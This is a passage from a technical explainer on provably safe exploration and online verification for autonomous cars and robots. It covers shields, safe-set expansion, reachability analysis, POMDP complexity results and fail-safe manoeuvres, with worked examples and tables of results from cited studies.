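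| Upper bound after also measuring cell 3 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.4 |

Cells 2 and 3 now have bounds below 4, so the agent may enter them. It measures 3.1 in cell 3, again with a margin of 0.3. This gives cell 4 a bound of $3.1+0.3+1=4.4$, so the agent stays out. More measurements in cell 3 will narrow the margin, but even an exact reading of 3.1 would leave a bound of $3.1+1=4.1$. The agent therefore never enters cell 4, although the cell is safe.

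Now suppose that cell 3 is a hollow the agent cannot climb out of. Its danger value is acceptable, but the agent couldn't return, so the safe set ends at cell 2. If cell 1 is also icy, and one in ten steps to the right from it carries the agent a cell too far, then cell 2 must also be excluded, because the agent could only reach it by risking a slide into the hollow. An agent that planned with the most likely outcome of each step would take that risk.

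Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, tested how much such slips matter. Their baseline was an earlier method that ignores randomness in movement and was designed for safe exploration towards a goal. They improved it for the comparison by letting it check its next intended state and replan. In the first test, a simulated robot crossed eight terrains with hazards such as craters. Each step went where the robot intended only 35% of the time and diagonally to one side otherwise. A second test used continuous positions. In the third, a simulated arm had to push past bottles of unknown weight without tipping any by more than 18 degrees.

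| Test | Method | Reached the goal | Broke the safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 trials | Baseline | 35% | 65% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous terrain, 425 trials | Baseline | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| | The same, relaxing $\beta$ when stuck | 88.5% | 9.9% |
| Bottles, 55 trials | Baseline | 36.4% | 50.9% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, less noise assumed | 81.8% | 3.6% |
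| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, more noise assumed | 76.4% | 0% |

If the trials are independent, zero violations in 80 trials is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3.7%, at 95% confidence. The continuous version drops the requirement that the robot be able to return safely, so it can get stuck. Shinde and colleagues attribute most of the continuous version's violations to poorly chosen settings of the Gaussian process, which determine how far the robot generalises from one measurement.

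The robot in these terrain tests knew its slip probabilities almost exactly and always knew its position. Only the danger of unvisited places was unknown. The method suits a rover on rough ground better than a car beside a parked van, because danger around the van doesn't vary smoothly from place to place. A child can be standing just a metre from empty pavement, so measurements in front of the van can't usefully bound the danger behind it.

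### Shields when everything is visible

A shield doesn't need danger to vary smoothly. It works from a list of states and of what each action can lead to. When the agent can see the full state, an algorithm computes the safe states before training by elimination. It starts with every state that is not itself a violation, $W_0=S\setminus S_{\text{unsafe}}$, and then repeats

$$W_{k+1}=\{s\in W_k:\text{ some action has all its possible outcomes in } W_k\}$$

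until nothing changes. A car one metre from a wall at full speed has not crashed yet, but every action leads to a crash, so the first pass removes that state. The next pass removes the states from which the car cannot avoid getting there. During training the agent may take any action whose possible outcomes all lie in the remaining set $W$. It can still explore at random, but only among those actions.

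In busy traffic, this rule may leave no actions to choose from. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) therefore used a probability threshold, like the junction planner's described earlier, for a car turning left across the paths of another car and a pedestrian. For example, the probability of never colliding might have to be above 0.99.

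That threshold does not limit the total risk over many actions. The probability computed for each action assumes that the car drives as safely as possible from the next step on, but the learner may take another risk instead. Suppose the learner could always avoid all risk but takes an action with a 0.9% chance of a collision a hundred times in a row. Each action passes the threshold, yet the chance of avoiding a collision throughout is $0.991^{100}$, or about 40%.

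### Shields when part of the state is hidden

An agent that cannot see the full state has to choose one action for all the states it might be in. As with the two doors, a set of states can be unsafe even though the agent would be safe in each of them if it knew which one it was in.

The shield works on belief supports because whether the agent is certain to stay safe depends only on which states are possible, not on how probable they are. The algorithm finds the collection $\mathcal W$ of all supports from which some policy is certain to stay safe. With support $B$, the agent may take action $a$ only if, for every observation $z$ that might follow, the updated support $B'$ is also in $\mathcal W$.

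In one example, an agent moves on a grid with two rows and four columns. It starts in column 1 of the upper row, and its goal is to reach column 4. One obstacle stands in column 3, in either the upper or the lower row. Column 2 is ice, so an agent that enters it slides into column 3 in the same row on the next step. A hedge hides column 3 from the agent's starting cell, but column 3 is visible from the cell below. The agent can go forward, change rows or wait.

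| Agent's cell in column 1 | Where the obstacle may be | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | Upper or lower row | Wait, change rows |
| Lower | Upper row | Wait, change rows, forward |
| Lower | Lower row | Wait, change rows |
| Upper | Lower row | Wait, change rows, forward |

At the start, the shield blocks "forward" because the agent could not stop on the ice and might slide into the obstacle. The agent can change rows, and from the lower cell it sees where the obstacle is. If the obstacle is in the lower row, the agent can return to the upper row and drive forward. Its sensors show the same hedge as before, but the support now contains one possibility instead of two. A filter that used only the current sensor reading would have to treat both situations the same way.

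The agent could also stay safe by waiting for ever. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* therefore uses shields that also exclude dead ends, which are supports from which the agent can no longer be sure of reaching its goal. The shield still can't make the agent move towards its goal, but if the agent keeps trying every allowed action whenever the same situation recurs, it will provably get there eventually. The proof gives no limit on how long this takes.

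The computation is demanding because a world with $n$ states has up to $2^n-1$ supports. The study's smallest world has 37 states and so up to about 137 billion supports. A solver for logical constraints avoids listing them all. It took 2 seconds for that world and 167 seconds for the largest, which has 5,976 states, though a street has far more states than that. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu later addressed this difficulty by computing shields for parts of a problem and combining them.

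### What a shield adds to good information

The study trained agents in six small grid worlds with hidden information. In one, a rover has a noisy fuel gauge, and in another, a robot must get past patrols it can see only at close range. The table shows the number of violations for one standard learning algorithm over 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six worlds. An episode is one run and can contain at most one violation.

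| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros confirm that the software works, but they don't test the theory's main assumption, because the shields were computed from models that matched the simulated worlds. The last two rows are more surprising. An agent whose shield is removed all at once has never learned what the shield was preventing. If the shield is instead switched off at random, with increasing frequency, the agent incurs a few penalties and learns to avoid nearly all of them. Removing the shield this way could help where a good model exists only in a simulator, although even 5 violations would be too many if each were a collision.

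The study also tested whether agents benefit from the shield's information without the shield itself. A state estimator gave some agents the current belief support as an extra input but left them free to choose any action. These agents learned faster than agents without the extra input, but the shield helped more. In the maze with traps, an unshielded agent that received its observations, the belief support and the list of actions the shield would have allowed still did much worse than a shielded agent that received only its observations. According to the study, agents with only the estimator also continued to make unsafe choices, but it gives no separate count of their violations. A plausible explanation is that an estimator summarises what has happened so far, and an agent that has never seen the consequences of a bad action has no reason to avoid it.

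Shields also sped up learning by keeping episodes going. In the maze, a random agent crashed after about 12 steps on average, whereas a shielded random agent reached the exit after about 47. When the agent had to evade a faster robot, the shield made little difference to the reward, because most of the actions it blocked would rarely have led to a collision. In very short episodes of the refuelling task, unshielded agents did better, because they risked running out of fuel and often didn't run out.

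### Limiting a learning driver's actions

A traffic scene has too many states to compute a shield for all of them in advance. Checking the learner's policy instead doesn't help much because, as Krasowski notes, every policy update would require a new proof. Her alternative is to check the available actions in the current scene each time the learner has to choose.

Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, used the inD dataset of drone recordings of traffic in Aachen, Germany. They took almost 5,000 scenes from three junctions, removed one vehicle from each scene and had a learning agent drive from that vehicle's starting position to its destination. The agent chose among 63 combinations of lane change, turning direction and acceleration, normally every 0.4 seconds.

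Before each choice, a safety layer planned the path that each sensible action would produce and added an emergency ending, in which the car would either brake as hard as possible to a stop or accelerate out of the junction and then stop. An action passed if, along the whole path including the ending, the car kept a safe distance from other vehicles in its lane and stayed out of any part of the junction that another vehicle could have reached by then. The learner chose among the actions that passed. If none did, the car carried out the emergency ending of its previous action, which had already passed the check.

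The table shows how often the trained agents reached their destination in scenes they had not trained on. The figures in brackets are the share of scenes in which they caused a collision.

| Safety check | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| Lane distances only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Junction conflicts only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
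| Both | 29.9% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.0%) | 28.8% (0.0%) |

With both checks, the agent caused no collisions in training or in the test, but it reached its destination less than a third of the time. Krasowski and colleagues blame conservative settings and expect traffic rules to help. Their junction check ignored who had priority, so the car gave way to anyone who might arrive. They left out a fourth, more complex junction because the checked agent mostly stopped there. At two junctions, the lane check alone reduced the collisions the agent caused and helped it reach its destination more often, apparently because it learned faster with fewer bad options. At Heckstraße, both results were slightly worse with the lane check.

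Nothing in these scenes was hidden from the agent, which received the exact position and speed of the vehicles around it. The researchers removed all pedestrians and cyclists, and excluded scenes in which another vehicle appeared close to the car during its first planning cycle, because the first check could not have allowed for it. A car coming out from behind a parked van appears in the same way, so the zero collision rate is little evidence of safety in such cases.

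Wang and Althoff gave their motorway agent continuous control of acceleration and steering, and added a safety layer that replaced each unsafe plan with the closest safe one. With this layer, the agent never caused a collision or left the road during training, and it learned much faster than the unprotected agent. However, when they fed random actions through the same layer, 11.5% of the scenes ended in a collision that they attributed to other vehicles. Some of these collisions may be artefacts of replaying recorded traffic, in which other drivers cannot brake for the agent's car. The layer was also too slow, taking 473 milliseconds on average when the car needed a new plan every 400, though Wang and Althoff say that faster code would reduce this time.

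### Doesn't a shield need a model of the unknown world?

Computing a shield requires some prior knowledge of the environment, which reduces the agent's need to explore, but it requires much less than a full model. It doesn't require the rewards, so the agent can still learn what is worth doing. To guarantee safety with certainty, it doesn't require the probabilities either, only the list of possible states, transitions and observations that the agent already uses to maintain its belief support.

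*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* proves that a shield against violations remains valid if the model includes every transition that can happen, even if it also includes some that cannot. A shield that also guarantees that the goal can be reached needs the exact list of transitions, because a route in the model might depend on one that never occurs. The probabilistic method of Bouton and colleagues needs more than a list of transitions, because its thresholds are meaningful only if the modelled probabilities are accurate or err on the side of caution.

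In the icy grid, the shield can allow a crash if its model is wrong. Suppose the obstacle can change rows, but the model treats it as fixed. The agent looks from the lower cell, sees the obstacle in the lower row, and returns to the upper row, where the shield allows it to drive forward. But the obstacle has since moved up, and the agent slides into it. A sensor that sometimes misses the obstacle can lead to the same crash if the model treats the sensor as perfect, because the support may no longer contain the true state.

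If the engineer adds the missing transitions and lets the obstacle change rows at any step, the shield is correct again. But the obstacle could then always move into the agent's path while the agent is on the ice, so the shield blocks "forward" in every case, and the agent stays safe but never crosses.

Safe-set expansion has the same weakness because it relies on an assumption about smoothness. If the danger in the row of cells could jump by 3 between neighbours but the agent assumed a limit of 1, the agent might violate the safety limit. If it assumed a limit of 3, it could not leave its starting cells, because the bound for cell 2 would be $1.8+3=4.8$.

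To be both useful and safe, the model must correctly rule out some events. If the obstacle in the grid needs at least three steps to change rows, an agent that sees it in the upper row can safely pass in the lower one. For a car, the corresponding limits are how hard other vehicles can brake or accelerate and how fast a person can run. Krasowski and colleagues assumed that no vehicle accelerates or brakes at more than 8 m/s², and they did not hold their car responsible for collisions caused by drivers who broke the traffic rules.

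## Why is safety harder to verify while driving than in advance?

Safety is easiest to verify when the car has a full map, knows its own state exactly and has a correct model of how it moves. One calculation can then find every state from which the car can stay safe forever. Derajić (2026) points out in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that in a fully known, static environment, an engineer could do this calculation once, before the robot goes into use.

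### A road known in advance

Let $s$ be the car's state, here its position and speed. Let $l(s)$ be its present margin, meaning the distance to the nearest obstacle, with a negative value inside an obstacle. Let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the car takes action $a$ from the set $A$. The value $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the car will ever have from $s$ onwards if it always acts as well as possible:

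$$V(s)=\min\Big(l(s),\ \max_{a\in A} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big).$$

The equation takes a minimum because the value cannot exceed the car's present margin, and a maximum because the car picks the action with the best future value. The largest safe set is $\{s : V(s)\ge 0\}$. To find it, a computer starts with $V_0=l$, substitutes $V_0$ into the right-hand side to get $V_1$, and repeats until the values stop changing.

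For example, a car drives towards a wall on a road divided into cells. At each step it can change its speed by at most one cell per step, and then it moves. It is two cells from the wall and travelling at three cells per step, so its margin is 2. After the first pass its value is 0, because even with full braking it moves two cells and reaches the wall. After the second pass the value is −1, because the car goes one cell further. Later passes change nothing, so the car can no longer avoid a crash, even though it has two clear cells in front of it.

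This is the elimination procedure for computing a shield, except that it computes a distance instead of a yes or no. In continuous time, the recursion becomes a differential equation, and the method is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The method can also allow for disturbances such as wind or wheel slip. For each action, the formula then takes the worst disturbance $d$ within known limits, $\max_a \min_d V(f(s,a,d))$.

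Nothing on the right-hand side depends on what the car sees while driving, because the map gives $l$, the physics gives $f$, and both are fixed. An engineer can therefore run the calculation overnight and store the result as a table, and the car only has to look up the entry for its current state.

On a simple road the table reduces to a formula. Suppose the car brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. From speed $v$ it stops within

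$$0.2v+\frac{v^2}{2\times 5}=0.2v+\frac{v^2}{10}$$

metres. If the road is clear for $D$ metres and then ends at a wall, the value is whatever remains after the hardest possible stop, $V=D-0.2v-v^2/10$. With $D=100$, the value reaches zero at 30.6 m/s (110 km/h), so the car may drive at up to that speed.

Public roads don't come with such a map. According to the Technical University of Munich's project page *Formal Methods for Active Trajectory Verification*, classical verification before launch is infeasible for autonomous vehicles because nobody knows the environment beforehand. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) argue in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* that neither road tests nor simulated tests can cover every scenario, even for a car that operates only under narrowly limited conditions.

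### The same road, seen 30 metres at a time

Suppose the same car is on the same road in fog and can see only 30 metres ahead. It has no evidence about the road beyond that. To be certain of never hitting anything, it has to treat the unseen road as occupied, which means setting $D=30$. The highest safe speed falls to 16.3 m/s (59 km/h).

At 20 m/s, the car needs 44 metres to stop. Its value is $100-44=56$ on the known road and $30-44=-14$ in the fog. The car, its brakes and the road surface are the same in both cases, so the same physical state is well inside the safe set or well outside it depending only on the information available.

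Treating the unseen road as clear would be worse. If the car drove at 30.6 m/s and a wall came into view 30 metres ahead, it would hit the wall at 26.5 m/s. But driving cautiously takes 61 seconds per kilometre instead of 33, and there is almost never a wall. These figures assume that anything hidden in the fog is stationary. A hidden vehicle driving towards the car would lower the safe speed further.

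There are too many possible maps to compute the car's safe set for each one in advance. Even a small map of 100 by 100 cells, each free or occupied, has $2^{10{,}000}$ versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits. The car therefore has to work out its safe set from what it has seen so far, and every scan that reveals something new changes the result.

Looking a short way ahead isn't enough, either. Suppose the car drives at 25 m/s in the fog and checks only that it will not hit anything during the next second. The check passes because the car covers only 25 of the 30 visible metres. But unless the next scan shows more clear road, the car then has 5 metres left and needs 67.5 metres to stop. A safe action now has to leave a safe action available later. The usual remedy, as Derajić describes it, is to require every plan to end in a state where the robot can remain safe indefinitely. The emergency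 endings in Krasowski's safety layer work similarly. For a robot that can stand still among fixed obstacles, the simplest such state is a standstill. Every plan then slows the car almost to a stop at the end, though the car rarely carries out that part.

With such a rule, a car that is safe at one moment remains safe at the next. At 16.3 m/s in the fog, the car always has a plan to stop within the road it has already seen. If the next scan reveals more clear road in time, the car replans and keeps its speed. Otherwise, it brakes as planned. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility, which means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will still have one at the next step.

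### Updating the safe set as the map grows

*An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) applies the full recursion to a robot that discovers its surroundings as it moves. The robot keeps a map $M_t$ of the space it has seen to be free up to time $t$ and treats everything outside $M_t$ as an obstacle. The margin $l_t$ is positive inside $M_t$ and negative outside. Any planner may drive the robot while it is inside the resulting safe set. At the boundary, a safety controller takes over and applies the action that maximises $V$ under the worst disturbance.

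In a static world, the robot can move without waiting for a new safe set. Free space stays free, so the map of it only grows, and the safe set grows with it. An old safe set is therefore smaller than it could be, but everything in it is still safe. If the calculation is slow, the robot has to drive more slowly, but the safety guarantee still holds.

How much speed it loses is easy to work out for the car in the fog. If the car relies on a scan that is $\tau$ seconds old, it has already used up $v\tau$ metres of the clear road in that scan, so it needs

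$$v(\tau+0.2)+\frac{v^2}{10}\le 30.$$

The limit is 16.3 m/s with a fresh scan, 12.3 m/s with a scan one second old, and 1.5 m/s, about walking pace, with a scan 20 seconds old.

Bajcsy and colleagues sped up the calculation in two ways. The first is a "warm start", in which the computer begins from the previous values of $V$ instead of from $l_t$, except at states that the latest scans have shown to be free. They prove that the new safe set lies inside the one that a full calculation would give, so any error makes the car more cautious. This is because the old values are nowhere higher than the new margins, and a recursion that starts lower can't finish higher.

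The other improvement, a local update, avoids recalculating states that nothing has affected:

1. The computer lists the newly free states and their neighbours on the grid.
2. It updates $V$ for the states on the list.
3. It removes those whose value did not change, and adds the neighbours of the rest.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

If the robot looks through a doorway, for example, the update starts with the part of the room it can now see and spreads back through the door only as far as the values change.

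In simulation, a small car had to get around a previously unknown obstacle. It could drive at 0.1 to 1 m/s, and disturbances could push it by up to 0.1 m/s in each direction. Since the car could not stop, its safe set could not consist of places to stand still. The researchers gave it either a laser scanner with a range of 3 metres in all directions or a camera with a 60-degree view and a range of 20 metres. They tried two planners, one that grows a random tree of possible paths and one that fits smooth curves. The table shows the average time per update.

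| Sensor and planner | Full calculation | Warm start | Local update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, random tree | 45.7 s | 26.3 s | 0.6 s |
| Camera, smooth curves | 51.7 s | 12.5 s | 0.9 s |
| Laser scanner, random tree | 21.1 s | 6.1 s | 1.1 s |
| Laser scanner, smooth curves | 25.3 s | 3.8 s | 1.2 s |

The car reached its goal without a collision in every combination. The local update wrongly excluded at most about 0.5% of the states, a small loss for a calculation that ran 19 to 77 times as fast. The safety controller intervened more often with the camera because its narrow view left more space unseen.

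Bajcsy and colleagues also tested the method with a planner that had learned to steer from camera images. In a simulated building, the robot hit a door when it used this planner alone. With the safety controller added, it turned on the spot to see more before going through. In a test on a real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, the robot ran into a chair with the planner alone but steered around it with the safety controller.

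The hardware test is weaker evidence than it looks because it tested the safe set without testing the perception that would normally supply its input. The researchers mapped the room beforehand, because mapping it live was slow and inaccurate, and then revealed to the robot only the part of the map within its camera's view. The guarantee itself requires a static world, perfect sensing within range and exact knowledge of the robot's state, none of which holds on a street.

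Faster hardware has since removed much of the delay for simple models. Srirangam, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *SCRAMPPI*, also treat unseen space as occupied, but they check whether a robot can still reach a place of refuge within a set time. On a graphics processor, they recomputed the whole solution for a robot with three state variables (position in two directions and heading) in 55 milliseconds on average and 182 at most. For a vehicle sliding on ice, which needs five state variables, a single calculation took 9.69 seconds, and they did it in advance with a known map. The grid had about 640,000 points in the first case and 21 million in the second, because the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, report that such grid methods are usually limited to fewer than six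 state variables.

A bigger problem for a car is that safe sets on a street can also shrink, because a person can walk into space that was empty a second ago. Srirangam and colleagues state that once the constraints have tightened, an old solution no longer justifies continuing. Tonkens and colleagues designed an algorithm for this case. When a new obstacle appears, it first shrinks its estimate of the safe set until every state in it is safe, and only then lets the estimate expand again. The estimate improves with every pass, but they acknowledge that the new obstacle may already have made the robot's current state unsafe, in which case no update can help. To keep a guarantee among moving people, a car has to account in advance for where they might go.

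### What the check takes for granted

The fog calculation used a braking rate of 5 m/s². Suppose the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2 m/s². A speed of 16.3 m/s with 30 metres of clear road still passes the check, because the car is still using the old braking rate. But the car needs 70 metres to stop, and would still be travelling at 12.7 m/s when it reached the end of the visible road. Repeating the check more often, or with finer arithmetic, wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every calculation would use the same wrong braking rate.

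Verification in advance also depends on assumptions, but engineers have months to examine them. While a car is driving, some of the assumptions come from its sensors, in a scene that nobody has examined. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stahl, Eicher and colleagues, 2020) describes a "supervisor" that checks each planned path of an autonomous race car before the car follows it. The paper lists six conditions for a safe path, the first of which is that the car has recognised every object correctly. Stahl and colleagues state that they assume this condition is met and that the perception system supplies the correct friction limit. They leave it to another function, or to measures such as radio messages between vehicles, to ensure that the data are right.

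A separate monitor can check some assumptions during operation. Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, verified a model of a delivery robot in advance on the assumption that no obstacle exceeds a certain speed. While the robot runs, the monitor checks that assumption against what the robot observes. In their example, the assumed limit is 0.2 and the robot meets an obstacle moving at 0.25, so the monitor reports the violation and the robot enters a safe state, normally by braking.

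This is useful, but the warning may come late. The robot decides when to brake by adding its own braking distance, the distance an obstacle could cover in that time, and a buffer. If braking takes 4 units of time, an obstacle at the assumed limit covers 0.8 units of distance and the faster one covers 1.0. Unless the buffer absorbs the extra 0.2, a robot that detects the higher speed only at the last moment will stop too late. A monitor also can't test assumptions about things the robot has not seen.

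One advantage of checking while driving is that developers can change the planner without verifying it again. The supervisor of Stahl and colleagues allows this because it examines only the path the planner produces, and Krasowski's safety layer has the same advantage. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues describe it as an open question whether developers must repeat tests after every software update.

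### When the state is a set

So far, the car's state has been known, and the car has treated everything outside its view as solid. It could instead reason about the possibilities, as in the POMDP of the child behind the van, but the theory of computation shows that there are limits to what any program can work out about such a problem.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy over a finite horizon, meaning a fixed number of steps, is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is no larger than the number of states. This makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

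The number of possible policies grows very quickly with the number of steps planned. Suppose the car can choose from four accelerations and observes either "someone" or "nobody" after each step. A policy has to name an action for every sequence of observations. Over three steps, that is 7 decisions and $4^7=16{,}384$ policies. Over five steps, it is 31 decisions and $4^{31}$ policies, more than four billion billion. Good algorithms don't check every policy, but a car still can't compute an exactly optimal one beyond a few steps, except in very simple scenes.

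With no limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning no program can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) offers the intuition that even a problem with finitely many states has infinitely many possible beliefs, so a program might have to search through infinitely many plans before it could tell whether a good enough one exists. One undecidable question is whether some policy reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold. For a car, the goal might be to arrive without a collision and the threshold 99.9999%. A developer may still be able to prove that such a policy exists for a particular car and a particular model, but no general tool can settle the question for every model.

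Discounting makes approximate answers possible, but it doesn't help much with safety. With a discount factor of 0.95, the discounted rewards after step 200 add up to less than a thousandth of the maximum reward for a single step. A planner can ignore them and lose almost nothing, but the penalty for a crash after step 200 would be discounted just as heavily.

If the car requires certainty instead of a probability, only the belief support matters, as with shields. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) therefore replaces the infinitely many beliefs with a finite model whose states are sets of possible states. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) reports that exponential time is enough to decide whether a policy exists that stays safe with probability one, and *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) cites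 the matching result that the problem is EXPTIME-complete. It is therefore proven that no method can avoid exponential time in the worst case, whereas the corresponding claim about PSPACE is only believed to be true.

Whether a car is certain to stay safe is therefore computable, but the car may not be able to finish the computation before it reaches the van. With 20 places where someone might be hiding, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations of occupied and empty places. Each possible support is a set of these combinations, so the number of possible supports has more than 300,000 digits.

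The problem is even harder for several cars that see different things and cannot share what they see. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) shows that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, even over a finite horizon, so it provably has no efficient general solution.

Researchers have looked for easier special cases. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) studies problems in which observations sometimes reveal the exact state, and shows that questions about probabilities that are undecidable in general can be answered in exponential time for these problems. Driving fits this case poorly, because by the time a car has seen behind one van, another is usually blocking its view ahead. *Open Problem* (2016) notes that finding the best policy is still NP-hard even when the agent has no memory and reacts only to its latest observation.

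### Why a car can still check its plans

These results are about finding a policy and about the worst case over all models. Verifying a car's next few seconds of driving is easier. The car starts from one known position and already has a plan, so it only has to check whether that plan is safe whatever the hidden part of the scene turns out to be.

The car can mark all the space that a person from any of the 20 hiding places could have reached by each moment, and test whether its plan stays out of that space, rather than check a million combinations separately. Over 3 seconds, in steps of 0.1 seconds, that takes 20 × 30 = 600 simple overlap tests. A plan that avoids all the marked space is safe in every combination. Bajcsy and colleagues used the same simplification when they treated unseen space as occupied, which replaced a vast number of possible maps with the single worst one.

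The horizon has to be short, both to save time and to limit uncertainty. According to the TUM page, uncertainty about other road users grows as the car looks further ahead. A pedestrian who can move at 2 m/s in any direction could be anywhere in a circle of about 13 square metres after one second and about 314 square metres after five, which may cover the whole road. TUM therefore verifies only the first part of the intended path, together with a fail-safe manoeuvre that ends in a safe state such as a standstill.

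The simpler check will reject some safe plans. It also does not account for what the car will see on the way. On the icy grid described earlier, no fixed sequence of moves that crosses the ice is safe for both positions of the obstacle, although an agent that looks first can cross safely. Repeating the check after every observation avoids many of these rejections, but the planner has to propose the move that lets the agent look.

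## How does a car verify its next manoeuvre?

A car is in an inevitable collision state if nothing it can do will prevent a future collision. In the earlier example of a road divided into cells, the car two cells from the wall and travelling at three cells per step was already in such a state before it hit anything. Ideally, a car would check directly that its plan never leads to one. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, point out that this check takes a lot of computation in traffic, and that most methods reduce the computation by predicting only one path for each road user. Requiring every plan to end in a safe state, such as a standstill, takes less computation, but it matters where the car stops.

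### Can a stopped car cause a crash?

A robot has passive safety if it is at rest whenever a collision happens. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved this property for a broad class of controllers, given an upper limit on how fast obstacles can move. But they also point out that a passively safe robot may still stop where others can no longer avoid it.

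For example, a car turns left across an oncoming lane and stops halfway because a pedestrian is crossing the side road. An oncoming car is 20 metres away at 14 m/s (50 km/h). Its driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². Stopping would take 33.6 metres (14 to react and 19.6 to brake), so the oncoming car hits the stopped one at about 11.7 m/s. The turning car caused the crash even though it was passively safe. A stopped car can also cause a crash without being hit, for instance if it stops just past a blind bend and a motorcyclist swerves around it into oncoming traffic.

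Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved a stronger property, passive friendly safety, in which the robot leaves others enough room to stop too. This property requires further assumptions about how hard others can brake and how quickly they react. Under it, the turning car could stop in the oncoming lane only if the nearest oncoming car were at least 33.6 metres away, or 47.6 metres if the oncoming driver took two seconds to react.

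No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. A car in a traffic jam, for example, cannot avoid being hit from behind. Althoff and Dolan (2014) give this example in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* and aim instead for legal safety, which means that the car does not cause a collision. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, define legal safety as never causing an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. The car that stopped in the oncoming lane was not legally safe, because the other driver had priority and did nothing illegal.

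### One verification cycle

Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, place the check between the planner, which proposes a path, and the controller, which steers and brakes. In each planning cycle, the car does the following:

1. It measures the position and speed of every visible road user, with error bounds. The result is a set $X_0$ of states the road user might be in.
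2. It computes each road user's reachable set,
$$\mathcal{R}(t)=\{\,x(t) : x(0)\in X_0 \text{ and } u(\tau)\in U \text{ for all } \tau\le t\,\},$$
where $u$ is what the road user does, such as steering or accelerating, and $U$ contains everything they are assumed to be able to do. The ground they could cover from those states is the occupancy $\mathcal{O}(t)$.
3. It takes the first part of the proposed path and attaches a fail-safe manoeuvre, which ends in a safe state.
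4. It computes its own occupancy $\mathcal{O}_{\text{ego}}(t)$ along the combined path, allowing for steering and braking errors.
5. It tests whether $\mathcal{O}_{\text{ego}}(t)$ overlaps any road user's $\mathcal{O}(t)$ at any time up to the end of the combined path.
6. If there is no overlap, it adopts the new path. Otherwise, it stays on the previous one, including that path's fail-safe manoeuvre.

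Suppose a car knows a pedestrian's position to within 0.2 metres, and the pedestrian moves at no more than 2 m/s. After one second, the pedestrian's centre lies within 2.2 metres of the measured point. The body extends up to another 0.3 metres, so at that moment the car must stay out of a circle with a radius of 2.5 metres around the measured point.

The car's own occupancy is harder to compute. Althoff and Dolan described their car with seven state variables, including its heading, its sideways slip and the angle of its front wheels, and added bounded disturbances for wind, rough roads and sensor noise. The grid methods used for maps usually can't handle that many variables, so their method simplifies the equations near the current set of possible states and counts the resulting error as extra uncertainty. A fixed safety margin would be simpler but would not work well. A car can stray more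 than a metre from its path in a sharp evasive manoeuvre, but a margin of even less than a metre all round could stop it from creeping through a gap between parked vehicles.

The car keeps moving while it checks a new path. Althoff and Dolan therefore start each new path at the point on the old one that the car will have reached when the check is finished. If checking a five-second path takes half a second, the new path starts where the car will be half a second after the check begins.

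Most planners assume that other road users will do what is most likely, such as hold their speed, but the fail-safe manoeuvre has to work for anything they might legally do. To avoid unnecessary braking, Pek and Althoff start it as late as possible, at what they call the time-to-react, the last moment on the proposed path when the car can still certainly reach safety.

### Why a safe option always remains

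Pek and Althoff prove by induction that the car always has a safe plan to follow. The argument follows, with each assumption marked where it is needed.

1. The car begins at a standstill. If its first proposed path fails the check, it stays where it is. *Assumption: it can remain there without causing a collision.*
2. Now suppose that in some later cycle the car is following a path that passed the check. That path avoids everything the other road users could do. *Assumptions: the car has detected every relevant road user, its measurements are within their error bounds, and the others keep to the limits and traffic rules used in the prediction.*
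3. The car's real movement also stays within its computed occupancy. *Assumption: the model of its brakes, tyres and steering is correct, or errs on the side of caution.*
4. The planner proposes a new path. If the path passes, the car adopts it and again has a complete safe plan.
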